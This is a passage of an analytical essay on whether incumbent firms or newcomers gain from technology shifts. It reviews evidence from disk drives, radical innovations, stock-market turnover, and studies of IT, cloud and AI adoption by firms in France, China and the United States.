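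The iPhone is a more revealing test because Christensen made a prediction in advance. In 2007 he told *BusinessWeek* that the theory implied Apple would not succeed with it, because it was a better phone for existing customers and Nokia and others would be strongly motivated to match it. They were motivated but failed to match it. In 2015 Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that the iPhone's later growth was better explained as disruption of the laptop. This may be a fair description of how people came to use smartphones, but a theory is difficult to prove wrong if the disrupted product can be changed after the event. Konno (2026) examined 149 publications on disruptive innovation and still found unresolved questions about its definition and how it works.

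Christensen's description of how a firm's best customers can mislead it remains useful, and the delays in disk drives are well documented. But the 77 cases give little reason to expect that a product that looks disruptive will usually displace the leading firms.

### How far disk drives resemble AI

A disk drive is a component, and computer makers chose it mainly by price, size and capacity. They could change suppliers without their customers having to learn anything new, and drives had almost no network effects. Some parts of the AI market are similar. A company that uses an AI model inside its own software can often switch to another developer's model, although it has to test the new one. A chatbot that remembers years of a person's conversations is harder to leave, and the disk-drive data are of little use for judging that kind of advantage.

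The results also provide little evidence about size itself, because Igami's model treats all incumbents as equally large. It measures the effect of already selling the old product, so a giant electronics company that had never made a 5.25-inch drive would count as an entrant. The results therefore cannot show whether a large incumbent would do better than a small one, or a large entrant better than a start-up.

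The result about cannibalisation is more likely to carry over to AI, but only for firms whose old sales AI would replace. A search engine that answers a question directly may have less room for advertisements, so its owner has a reason to hesitate. A cloud provider has much less reason to hesitate, because customers who use AI need more computing power. Based on the disk-drive evidence, we would expect only the search company to delay, even if both are incumbents of similar size and technical skill.

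The comparison with AI is limited because drive makers broadly agreed on which sizes were coming, so an incumbent mostly had to decide when to follow. AI companies have no such shared plan. One of them could invest early and heavily, without trying to protect its existing sales, and still build the wrong product.

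## Counts across many innovations and many companies

Disk drives are a single industry, and IBM, Nokia and Microsoft became popular case studies because something dramatic happened to them. Counting every outcome in a set of innovations or companies chosen by a fixed rule gives a better idea of how often incumbents lose, though it shows less about the causes.

### Who first sold radical innovations

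Many writers on business in the 1990s believed that large incumbents rarely introduce radically new products. In *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), Chandy and Tellis tested this belief on 49 kinds of consumer durables and office products, each of which sold more than a million units in 1994. One author and nine assistants spent four years searching more than 250 books and 500 articles to find which firm first sold each major innovation since 1850. They identified 93 innovations and found reliable information on 64, from the mechanical refrigerator of 1851 to the digital high-definition television of 1998. Three experts scored each innovation from 1 to 9 on how different its core technology was from the previous product's, and on how much more it offered customers. The 53 that averaged at least 5 on both scores counted as radical.

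Incumbents were first to sell 47% of the radical innovations, so neither they nor new entrants had a clear lead over the whole period. But the group that led changed after the Second World War. Large firms in this table are those with more than 2,500 employees.

| Who was first to sell | Before the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 73% | 26% |
| Incumbents | 27% | 74% |
| Small and medium firms | 83% | 26% |
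| Large firms | 17% | 74% |

These percentages are based on 30 older innovations and 23 recent ones. With only 23, the incumbents' underlying share since the war could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 87%, but the reversal is too large to explain by chance.

Chandy and Tellis also divided the 53 innovations by size and incumbency together:

| | Small and medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
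| Newcomers | 42% | 11% |
| Incumbents | 17% | 30% |

They concluded that size seems to help incumbents and hurt newcomers. But much of this pattern comes from combining the periods before and after the war. Before the war, most innovators were both small and new to the market, and after it, most were both large and established. If size and incumbency had been unrelated within each period, the change over time alone would have produced 38%, 15%, 21% and 26%, close to the actual figures. Large newcomers, which did so well in phones and cloud computing, were first with only about six of the 53 innovations.

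Large firms rose from 0.04% of American manufacturers in 1909 to only 0.22% in 1967. Any one large firm was therefore far more likely to be first than any one small firm, even before the war, when small firms as a group were well ahead. This comparison overstates large firms' advantage, because a company with 50,000 workers has as many people as a thousand companies with 50. Most small manufacturers also made unrelated products and never tried to invent a refrigerator or a copier. Comparing firms by their research spending would be fairer, but nobody has those figures for 1909.

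In a statistical analysis of all 64 innovations, large firms' innovations scored as less radical than small firms' in the early years but more radical in recent ones, so the large firms' recent innovations were not minor ones that had barely passed the test. Size, incumbency, date and country together explained only 19% of the variation in the scores.

Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons for the change, though they say they could not measure either. Technology became more complex and expensive to develop, and large companies reorganised into divisions that had their own budgets and could compete with one another. For example, Seiko, a large, established Japanese watchmaker, had two divisions with separate research and factories, and a contest between them produced the first analogue quartz watch in 1969. One of the dominant Swiss makers of mechanical watches did not sell quartz watches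 until much later, when its position was already weak.

### Who profited

The sample ends in 1998 and includes no software or online services. Because every product category had to be selling well in 1994, innovations that failed are mostly missing, along with the firms that lost money on them. A count of who was first also leaves out what happened to those firms later. MITS sold the first desktop computer in 1975, but another company bought MITS two years later. Osborne sold the first portable computer in 1981 and went bankrupt in 1983. Golder and Tellis had already found that such failures are common among pioneers.

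Counting only the first seller understates how well incumbents do if they often wait for somebody else to create a market and then enter it, as Chandy and Tellis think likely. Sorescu, Chandy and Prabhu (2003), in *Sources and Financial Consequences of Radical Innovation*, studied the financial rewards directly in the drug industry. A minority of firms introduced most of the radical drugs, and the rewards varied greatly between firms. Companies gained much more from a radical drug if they gave it more marketing and technical support or already had a broad range of products. Teece's argument about complementary assets predicts this for inventions that are easy to copy, but such assets mattered even for drugs, which patents protect unusually well.

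A smaller firm can still keep the profit if its patents are strong enough. In the 1940s Kodak and other large companies turned down the chance to develop a dry-ink copier. Haloid, a medium-sized maker of photographic copiers, accepted. It invested $25,000 in 1947, when its yearly profit was $138,000, and a research institute and the US Army's Signal Corps helped with the rest. Haloid bought many of the key patents and later changed its name to Xerox.

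### When dominant firms invest

Some incumbents invest heavily in a new technology and others hardly at all. In *What Will the Future Bring?*, Chandy, Prabhu and Antia (2003) argue that a dominant firm's larger market share and greater spending on the old product make it reluctant to change, but that it also has more money than its competitors to invest in the new technology.

The first test was a business game in which teams of MBA students ran 40 competing firms. Each team could spend its budget on an existing kind of product or on a radically new one. Wealth increased the share of spending that went to the new product, while a large market share reduced it, but the effect of wealth was about twice as strong. Past spending on the old product had a smaller negative effect. Overall, the dominant firms invested more in the new product than the others.

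Halfway through a second game, which had 30 firms, the teams received a memo about the new technology's likely effects. Teams that expected it to make their old products obsolete invested more in it than teams that expected no effect, and the dominant firms reacted most strongly. Teams that expected the technology to improve their old products invested less. Chandy and colleagues had assumed these teams would see no urgent reason to switch.

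In 1999 and 2000, as internet banking was spreading, the researchers also surveyed 189 American banks with branches, because students playing a game do not risk their own company's money. The more dominant banks invested slightly more in internet banking. Dominance raised investment more among banks that expected the internet to make branches obsolete than among banks that expected it to help their branches. But the result for banks that expected obsolescence is based on only about 19 banks, roughly a tenth of the sample.

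This fits the theory that an incumbent invests when it thinks somebody will otherwise take its market. The investment may still fail, as Nokia's did. The games and the survey left out newcomers, such as online-only banks, so they help explain which incumbents invest but not whether incumbents invest more than entrants.

### Old and new firms on the stock market

Researchers can use stock-market values to follow whole companies instead of single products. American share prices fell sharply in the early 1970s and stayed low until the early 1980s. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) attribute this to the arrival of computers. They argue that investors realised early on that existing companies were not ready to use the new technology and that new firms would eventually bring it in, so share prices fell at once. The new firms added nothing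 to the stock market's value until they listed their shares, as Microsoft did in 1986.

*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of listed American companies fell from 113% of the country's yearly output in 1968 to 45% in 1974, then recovered to 132% by 1996. Companies that had been on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996. Most of those older companies were potential adopters of computers rather than suppliers, so the evidence covers a much wider group of firms than IBM and its rivals.

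Jovanovic argues that the quadrupling of oil prices in 1973 and 1974 could not have done so much damage, because oil was too small a part of companies' costs. The shares of companies that used a lot of oil also fell no more than others. An oil shock should have hurt current profits more than future ones, so share prices should have fallen less than the economy did. Share prices fell most in the industries that relied most on information technology.

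This last fact is the best evidence for the theory, but the theory also requires investors to have foreseen by early 1973, before anybody could buy a personal computer, what computers would do to established companies in the 1980s. Microsoft's own managers misjudged how fast the web would spread over just the next year or so. Inflation was also rising in the early 1970s, and many economists think it depressed share prices.

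The figure of less than a fifth does not depend on what investors foresaw, but it can mislead because some newly listed companies are old firms. When AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, broke up in 1984, seven regional phone companies joined the stock market with businesses that were many decades old. Other old firms had sold shares outside the major exchanges in 1968 and listed later. Unless researchers trace each company's origins, they will count such firms as new and overstate how much old firms lost to new ones.

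Companies also decline without a technology shift. Firms listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the stock market's value each year until the early 1970s, which halves a share in about 31 years. After 1974 they lost 3.4% a year, which halves it in about 20 years. If computers caused the whole difference, they made an existing decline about 50% faster.

Between 1974 and 1982, the shares of small companies did nearly four times as well as the S&P 500, an index of large ones, but by 1990 large companies as a group had fully caught up. Jovanovic thinks the threat of takeover forced some old companies to adapt, but also points out that many of the newly large companies, such as Microsoft and Dell, were young.

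### Turnover among the most valuable technology companies

The leading technology companies have been replaced quickly. The consultancy Bain's *How Tech Leaders Commercialize Innovation* (2024) reports that half of the 25 most valuable typically drop out of that group every ten years. The investment firm BOND compared the 30 most valuable listed technology companies of 1995 and 2025 and found only five on both lists: Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco, IBM and AT&T. That is equivalent to about 55% staying each decade, close to the 50% implied by Bain's figure.

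Even such a simple count depends on which firms are treated as the same company. The AT&T of 2025 is one of the seven regional phone companies created by the 1984 break-up of the original AT&T. It bought its former parent in 2005 and took its name. Some of the companies that joined the list were also not new, including Apple, Samsung and Siemens, which was founded before the telephone was invented.

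Shorter rankings are even more sensitive to definitions. Pulse Ghana's *A look at the most valuable tech companies from 10 years ago* lists a top ten for 2010 that includes the payment company Visa but not Google. The magazine Dataquest's ranking from about the same time puts Google fourth, with a value of $151 billion. Pulse Ghana names only Microsoft and Apple as still dominant in 2020, but Google would have lasted too under Dataquest's definition. In a list of ten, one such decision changes the survival rate by ten percentage points.

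A company can also fall in the rankings without shrinking. IBM was the world's most valuable technology company for many years (The Chip Letter, *How Big was IBM?*). In October 2007, when Apple was about to overtake it, IBM was worth $156 billion (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007, *Apple Worth More than IBM*). In the Dataquest ranking, it came third, at $158 billion. IBM later dropped out of the top group mainly because other companies grew to many times its size.

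Leaders seem to be lasting longer now, but the evidence is weak. Three of the five most valuable technology companies in 2024 (Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company) were also among the leaders in 2009. At the usual rate of turnover, about 35% of leaders would remain leaders for 15 years, and the chance that at least three of five would do so is about one in four. Even if turnover has not slowed, we would expect the very largest companies to last longer than the company ranked 25th, because they have further to fall.

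The evidence of rising concentration is stronger. The top five companies held 53% of the top 20's total value in about 2014 and 63% in 2024, and Bain (2025) puts their share at more than 70% a year later. Technology companies have also grown relative to other large firms. In 2006 Microsoft was the only technology company near the top of the world's most valuable companies, but in August 2016 technology companies briefly held all top five places, according to the World Economic Forum's *Farewell oil, hello tech* (2016).

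In a working paper, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) predicted that the stock market would probably fall and then recover after any major technology shift. But the most valuable technology companies quickly became more valuable after ChatGPT's release, which fits poorly with the theory that new technology first lowers the value of listed companies. One likely reason is that large listed companies were already developing AI themselves, whereas in 1973 many of the future leaders in computing did not yet exist.

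### Why leaders may be lasting longer

Bain mainly credits better management. It argues that today's leaders are more willing to compete with their own products, as Microsoft did when its cloud service took sales from its server software. It also cites Nvidia, which used profits from video game chips to develop chips for AI. But Bain sells advice to managers, and it picked these examples after the companies had succeeded. IBM also set up a bold new personal computer business and still lost its lead.

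Money may matter more, because a company that can pay for many projects at once is less likely to miss the important one. According to Bain, the five largest American technology companies spent $223 billion on research and development in 2023, about 1.6 times all venture capital investment in the country.

Patents allow a broader test of whether large firms have become more inventive. Choi, Braguinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, counted American patents that combined two kinds of technology for the first time, such as Nike's 2006 application for shoes and clothing that transmit data wirelessly. The largest firms' share of these novel patents fell from 1980 until about 2000, then rose to its highest level of the period by the mid-2010s. Individual firms also filed more novel patents as they became very large, so the rise did not come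 only from more inventive firms replacing less inventive ones among the largest.

After 2001, other inventors also built on the largest firms' new combinations more often than on those of smaller firms. This makes it harder to argue that the largest firms have lasted only by blocking competitors. Choi and colleagues link the change to the largest firms' growing cash reserves and their inventors' wider range of expertise. But a patent does not guarantee a successful product, and 42% of the novel patents led to no further patents on the same combination within five years.

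The patent figures also suggest that large firms have not become steadily more important since the war. Chandy and Tellis's count shows their importance growing after 1945, but their share of novel patents fell through the 1980s and 1990s before recovering. Although the two studies measure different things, extending the postwar trend would have given the wrong forecast for those two decades.

Acquisitions are another possible explanation. Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft each bought more technology companies between 2010 and 2020 than other leading acquirers did on average, and the companies they bought were younger (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2022, *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?*). Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe report that each of the five made hundreds of acquisitions, many in markets adjacent to its own.

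The number of deals is a poor measure of their effect, because a single purchase, such as Android or WhatsApp, can matter more than a hundred others. *Serial Acquisitions in Tech*, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, studied companies that made repeated purchases in the same field. Listed companies that began such a series tended to have a higher market value, but the study found no significant change in how competitive their markets were. This average result could hide a few deals with large effects. The higher value could also be a cause of the purchases, since a company with expensive shares can afford to buy more.

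Acquisitions cannot explain the earlier rise of large firms. Chandy and Tellis found that incumbents and large firms had rarely obtained their innovations by buying smaller companies.

Weaker antitrust enforcement could have made acquisitions easier. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* notes that competition authorities reviewed few of the large platforms' purchases. But after the United States relaxed its merger policy in the early 1980s, the largest firms' share of novel patents kept falling for nearly two decades, and turnover among technology leaders was high. Lax enforcement alone therefore does not seem to be enough, although it may have mattered more once the leaders had the cash to buy any promising start-up.

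These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. The same cash pays for research and acquisitions, and a chief executive who buys the right start-up early looks far-sighted partly because no regulator stopped the deal.

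## Statistical studies of firms that adopted computers and cloud services

Most companies use computers and software rather than supply them. A supermarket chain, for example, gains an advantage from computers if they help it more than they help its competitors. Economists can compare firms that spent a lot on technology with similar firms that spent little. But successful firms can afford more technology, so a link between computer spending and growth may only mean that growing firms buy more computers.

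### A century of rising concentration

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used census data to show that concentration had risen in American industries since the 1980s. Their "superstar firms" are the most productive companies in an industry, which take a growing share of its sales and spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages than other firms. Computers spread through offices in the same decades, so they are a plausible cause.

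That explanation looks less complete over a longer period. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics on all American corporations from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The largest 1% by sales made 60% of all sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. The table gives the largest 1%'s share of assets in four sectors.

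| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Mining | 54 | 59 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Retail and wholesale | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |

In manufacturing and mining, most of the increase in the top 1% of firms' share came before the 1980s, when few firms had many computers, so something else must have caused much of it. In services and trade, most of the increase came later, which is more consistent with computers being a cause. This difference in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top manufacturers' share had little room left to rise. The share held by the other 99% of manufacturers fell from 33% to 15% by the 1970s and then to 5%, and the second fall was slightly larger in proportion.

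The largest 1% is also a big group, with about 4,600 corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010. If thousands of tiny firms register, the largest 1% includes more firms, and its share can rise even if no company has grown. Kwon and colleagues therefore also compared the largest 1% with the largest 10%, a comparison that tiny firms affect little, and found a similar increase. National and local concentration can also move in opposite directions. When a national chain opens a second shop in a town that had only one, the chain's national share rises but concentration in the town falls.

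In a 2021 draft with the same title, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann reported that concentration rose most in industries and periods with heavy investment in research and information technology (IT). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that computers may have continued an older trend towards production methods with high fixed costs.

### Computers and firm size

The first statistical studies suggested that computers made firms smaller. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) used American industry data from 1976 to 1989 and found that average firm size fell after industries invested in IT. One explanation was that computers made it cheaper to deal with outside suppliers, so firms bought things they had previously made themselves.

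Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, found the opposite for a later period. They argue that newer software, such as systems that handle a whole company's accounts, staff and stock, made it much cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, which helps large firms most. They used confidential census records on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013 and compared each firm with itself in other years. When a firm spent 1% more on IT per worker, its sales were about 0.1% higher, or more than $1 million a year for the average firm. The increase was larger for large firms.

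Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the share of each industry's workers who had desk jobs in 2000 to test whether IT caused the extra sales. Industries with many desk workers had a reason to buy more computers, however well any one firm was doing. If sales grew faster in those industries, computers may be the cause, provided that desk work does not affect growth in some other way. That is a strong assumption, because finance, for example, has many desk workers but also went through a crisis and new regulation during those years. The measure also cannot distinguish between firms in the same industry, because they all get the same value.

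The effect on sales remained under this test, but a smaller effect on employment disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this "scale without mass" because firms sold more without hiring many more people. The results provide little evidence about small businesses, since the average firm in the sample had 3,800 workers and 77 sites.

The effect on concentration was small. When an industry spent 1% more on IT per worker, its top four firms' share of sales rose by about 0.01%. At that rate, doubling IT spending per worker would add less than one percentage point. In American retail industries, the top four firms' average share rose from 30% in the 1990s to more than 40% in the 2010s, according to the economics publication ProMarket. IT spending in general could explain only a little of that increase.

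Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, concluded instead that IT accounts for much of the growth in American concentration since 1980. The results may differ because Bessen studied proprietary IT, the systems that a firm keeps for its own use, such as a retailer's own system for predicting demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted equipment and software of every kind, including products available to every competitor, such as word processors. The two studies are not fully independent, because the desk-job measure came from Bessen's work.

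### Why building a system favours large firms

Building a system in-house is a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales. A chain of a thousand shops can therefore justify building stock-control software that would be too expensive for a chain of ten.

Large firms may also gain more from IT because they can copy good methods across more branches. In the model that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, IT lets a company with branches in many cities spread the methods of its best branch to the less efficient ones, so a firm with a single branch gains nothing this way. Their main example is Walmart, which used computers to manage its supply chain and repeated the same way of working across its shops. Its market share grew from 9% in 1987 to about 30% around 2000, though this is a single example, chosen after the company had succeeded.

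In the same model, the effect of investment on concentration depends on which firms invest as well as how much they invest. In a local market with n firms, an investment by a firm with more than 2/(n + 1) of the market always raises concentration. With nine firms, that threshold is 20%. Concentration falls if one of the smallest firms invests and catches up.

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) give another reason in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise it, firms use proportionately more IT as they grow, so a fall in its price helps large firms more than small ones. Suppose IT makes up 2% of a small firm's costs and 4% of a large firm's. If the price of IT halves, the small firm saves 1% of its costs and the large firm saves 2%, even if neither changes how much IT it uses.

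### What changes when firms rent computing

Cloud computing turns much of this fixed cost into a variable cost, which rises and falls with use. Suppose a firm that runs its own servers pays $500,000 a year plus $1 per unit of computing, while a cloud provider charges $3 a unit with no fixed fee. A small firm that needs 50,000 units a year would pay $11 a unit with its own servers but $3 in the cloud. A large firm that needs a million units a year would pay $1.50 a unit with its own servers, so it keeps them. Renting cuts the small firm's disadvantage from $9.50 a unit to $1.50.

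Firms also have to learn how to use the computing they rent. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 100,000 firms that rented more than a billion virtual machines, which are portions of a cloud provider's servers. The researchers measured waste by identifying machines that a firm paid for but never used, or that were larger than it needed. New customers became about 33% more efficient in their first year and 44% more efficient by the end of their fourth, then stopped improving. This learning is partly a fixed cost that renting does not remove. But firm size did not simply explain the wide differences in efficiency, so large firms do not seem to have had an overwhelming advantage in learning.

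### Cloud services and growth in France

Caldarola and Fontanelli (2024), in *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration*, tested whether smaller firms gain more from the cloud. They linked two French government surveys, each of about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees, to the firms' accounts and staff records. In 2017, 33% of the firms paid for cloud services other than email. The share was 65% among the fifth of firms with the highest sales and 13% among the fifth with the lowest.

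The two researchers compared firms' sales growth over seven years, either from 2009 to 2016 or from 2011 to 2018. Few French firms probably bought cloud services before 2009, so most of the effect should fall within those years. After the researchers allowed for differences such as age, industry and the share of IT staff, they found that cloud users' sales grew by about 15% more than those of other firms. The gain was about six percentage points smaller for every tenfold increase in a firm's initial sales.

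The cloud users may have been better managed to begin with. To account for this, Caldarola and Fontanelli used data on lightning strikes, which cause power surges that damage equipment and interrupt broadband. This makes fast connections more expensive to provide and cloud services harder to use. Lightning strikes regardless of how well firms are managed, so if it affects growth only by discouraging cloud use, it can help to isolate the cloud's effect. With this method, the estimated gain was about 13%, and it still declined with firm size at about the same rate.

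But the lightning measure is weaker than it sounds because it partly captures how rural a place is. Caldarola and Fontanelli divided the number of strikes in each municipality by its population, so thinly populated places score highly even if they have ordinary weather. Rural firms may grow at a different rate for other reasons. They found no direct link between the measure and growth, which is somewhat reassuring. The sample included only firms that had sales at both the start and end of the seven years, so it omits firms that closed.

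The more detailed results fit the idea that renting replaces a fixed cost. Small firms' relative advantage was greatest for computing power, which would probably be the hardest service for them to provide themselves. The gain from computing power fell by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in firm size, compared with eight for software and six for storage. Cloud users also increased IT staff's share of working hours, and small firms increased it most. The cloud seems to have saved small firms the cost of servers and also helped them start using other digital technology.

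Concentration also grew more slowly in industries where more firms used the cloud. Where the share of firms using it was ten percentage points higher, the Herfindahl index grew by about five percentage points less over the seven years. The link held for cloud use by firms with fewer than 250 employees but not for use by larger ones. This is again only a correlation, based on 118 observations of broad industries.

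### Young firms and the cost of starting up

Besides being small, young firms have the advantage of having no old servers to replace. Among French firms of similar size, the younger ones were more likely to use the cloud. Caldarola and Fontanelli suggest this is because older firms had already spent money they could not recover on their own equipment and software. They also cite studies by Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran and by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis that found larger benefits for younger firms.

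*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that venture capitalists changed how they financed young software and service companies when cheaper computing reduced the cost of starting one. Entrepreneurs who once needed money for servers before they had any customers could now rent a little computing and see whether anyone wanted the product.

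If starting a firm becomes cheaper, more people will try weaker ideas and more of their firms will fail, so the number that survive may not rise. To find out whether the cloud helps newcomers as a group, researchers therefore need to count both the firms that open and the firms that close.

### Cloud and AI compared in China

In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) studied firms across the whole of China. They tracked entry and exit in 89 industries from 2007 to 2018 using the official register, which covers even the smallest companies because Chinese law requires firms to register when they open and deregister when they close. They measured concentration with a yearly tax survey of about 500,000 firms, which ended in 2016.

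The study depends on a sudden fall in the price of computing in 2013. China had kept foreign cloud providers out, but that year it let them in if they worked with a Chinese partner. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM announced that they would enter. In the same year, several Chinese providers, including Tencent, opened their services to the public, and Alibaba improved its technology. A long price war followed. Companies that used AI also rented computing power, so the fall in price made AI as well as cloud services cheaper.

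Lu and colleagues expected cloud services and AI to have different effects. Cloud services reduce the fixed cost of starting a business. AI, in their account, increases fixed costs because a firm needs specialists and a lot of data, but it becomes cheaper per unit as the firm grows, so they expected it to help firms above a certain size and hurt those below it.

The researchers could not observe which firms on the register used cloud services or AI, so they searched the business description that each firm had to file. An industry's exposure to the cloud was the share of its firms in 2012 whose descriptions contained words such as "online", "e-commerce" or "software". For AI, the words included "machine learning", "face recognition", "intelligence" and "automation". The researchers then compared how industries with higher and lower exposure changed after 2013.

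The table shows the estimated effect of being one standard deviation more exposed, a typical gap between an industry and the average. Small, medium and large firms are the bottom, middle and top thirds by registered capital.

| Outcome after 2013 | Cloud | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | 13% to 25% higher | no clear change |
| Chance that a small firm closes | 18% higher | 1% higher |
| Chance that a medium firm closes | 14% higher | 5% lower |
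| Chance that a large firm closes | 12% higher | 22% lower |
| Concentration, measured by sales | 19% to 28% lower | 10% to 14% higher |
| Concentration, measured by assets | 22% to 35% lower | 11% to 19% higher |

In industries that relied on the cloud, more firms opened and more closed, and the average firm's sales fell by 14%. Some of the closures may be new firms failing, but large firms also closed more often and became more likely to be bought. In industries exposed to AI, large firms closed less often and became less likely to be bought, while small firms' chance of closing barely changed.

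The changes in concentration are large in percentage terms, but concentration was low to begin with. The results imply an average Herfindahl index of about 400 for sales before 2013, the same as in an industry with 25 equally sized firms. A 14% increase raises it to about 456, equivalent to about 22 such firms. These are national figures, so local markets could have changed differently.

### How far to trust the Chinese results

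The AI measure is the weakest part of the study. The Chinese word the researchers searched for as "intelligence" also means "smart", as in "smartphone", and "automation" covers much ordinary factory machinery. By this measure, construction was the third most exposed sector in 2012, which suggests that the search picked up much besides machine learning. The descriptions also list what a firm sells, so they may identify suppliers of a technology better than its users. Software and internet services were among the industries most exposed to the cloud. The French study left out IT service firms to avoid this problem.

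The large register also makes the evidence that AI reduced closures look more certain than it is. Lu and colleagues had more than 200 million yearly observations of firms, but exposure to AI varied only between 89 industries. When they counted closures by industry instead, AI's average effect was too small to distinguish from chance, although a year-by-year version showed a significant fall after 2013. They found no clear change in entry, but AI may still have affected it, since the estimates were all positive and one version found a significant increase. Average firm size did not rise in industries exposed to AI, and by one measure it fell, whereas we would expect it to rise if AI was helping large firms pull ahead.

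Two changes in Chinese government policy could also have affected the results. In 2014 the government abolished the minimum capital requirement for new companies, and in 2015 it began a campaign to encourage people to start businesses. The results for entry and exit held when Lu and colleagues accounted for the first change, and when they used only the years 2011 to 2014 to avoid the second. But the study relies on a single price cut for both technologies, so anything else that affected online businesses and automated factories differently after 2013 could produce a similar pattern.

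### Rented or built

The French and Chinese studies both suggest that the cloud reduced concentration among the firms that adopted it, at a time when a few providers dominated its supply. The French study observed which firms used the cloud but left out those that closed. The Chinese study included closures but relied on guesses about which firms used the cloud. Because the two studies agree despite these different weaknesses, the cloud results are more convincing than the AI results.

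Together with the work on proprietary IT, these studies suggest that a technology favours large adopters if each firm has to build its own version, and favours them less, or even helps small firms more, if anyone can rent it. A separate test by Lu and colleagues supports the idea that building requires more fixed investment than renting. Among companies on the Chinese stock market, those that started using the cloud later had about 4 yuan less in fixed assets for every 100 yuan of revenue. Those that started using AI had about 3 yuan more, although this result was only marginally significant.

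However, none of the studies compares rented and built versions of the same technology. The closest thing to a direct test is the French finding that small firms' advantage was greatest for the services that were hardest to build. AI also differs from the cloud. Large firms have more data, for instance, which might help them even if they rented the AI.

The distinction matters for today's AI because the way firms get AI has changed since the Chinese data ended in 2018. A firm that wanted AI then often had to hire specialists and train a model on its own data, but it can now pay a supplier for each use of a ready-made model. Large firms' advantage should now be smaller if it came from being able to afford to build models, but it could last if it came from having more data.

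## Statistical studies of firms that adopted AI

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) followed listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Companies that added more AI specialists grew faster, but the smallest third gained almost nothing from doing so. The results may not apply to generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, because the companies studied mostly built their own AI, whereas firms usually rent generative AI by subscription.

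### Counting AI specialists

Companies rarely report what they spend on AI, so Babina and colleagues counted the people who worked on it. Using 180 million online job advertisements, they calculated how often each of about 15,000 skills appeared with a core AI term such as "machine learning". TensorFlow, a tool for building AI models, scored 0.9, meaning 90% of the advertisements that asked for it also contained a core term, while Microsoft Office scored 0.003. They then searched a database of 535 million people's careers for the 67 highest-scoring terms. Anyone with one of these terms in their job title, job description, patents or publications counted as one of their employer's AI workers.

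AI workers made up only 0.04% of staff at listed companies in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. At the median company, their share did not rise between 2010 and 2018. Companies that had high sales or a lot of cash in 2010 tended to add the most AI workers.

The main comparison covers 1,052 companies. Companies whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than average had extra sales growth of 19.5% over the eight years, or about 2% a year. Their employment grew by an extra 18.1% and their market value by an extra 22.3%. Babina and colleagues warn that this is not the return on hiring AI staff alone, because companies that hired AI staff probably also spent more on developing products. The extra growth seemed to come from new products. The same increase in the share of AI workers went with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, but sales per worker did not change and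 costs rose about as fast as sales.

### Results by firm size

Babina and colleagues also divided the companies in each sector into thirds by number of employees in 2010. The table shows the extra growth from 2010 to 2018 associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI workers.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
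| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

The difference between the smallest and largest thirds is too big to be due to chance. But the middle third gained almost as much as the largest, and the overall result hardly changed when the researchers left out the largest 5% of companies, so a few very large companies do not explain it. Even the companies in the smallest third were all listed on a stock exchange and had at least 20 employees in the United States, so they were not small businesses in the everyday sense.

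Babina and colleagues think large companies gained more because they had more data, which a business collects as it operates. For example, a biotech company that has tested many molecules can use the results to train a model that predicts which new ones will work.

Another possible explanation is that the measure works badly for small companies. A company at the 90th percentile raised its share of AI workers by 0.35 percentage points, which is 350 people at a company with 100,000 employees but less than one person at a company with 200. If a small company's only AI specialist has an out-of-date résumé, its measured AI share is completely wrong. Such random errors push the estimated effect towards zero. The researchers gave more weight to companies with more résumés, which helps when comparing large companies with small ones but does not make the small companies' figures accurate. The smallest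 companies may therefore have benefited in ways the study could not detect.

### Growing firms also buy AI

Companies with more AI staff could grow faster even if AI had no effect on growth. Suppose half of all companies will grow by 30% and the other half by 10%, whether or not they use AI. Three-quarters of the fast-growing companies invest in AI because they have money to spend, but only a quarter of the slow-growing ones do. The companies that invested in AI will then grow by 25% on average and the others by 15%. A researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference of ten percentage points to AI.

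This could also distort a comparison by size. If growing large companies can afford specialists but growing small ones cannot, AI and growth will be correlated only among large companies, which is roughly what the table shows.

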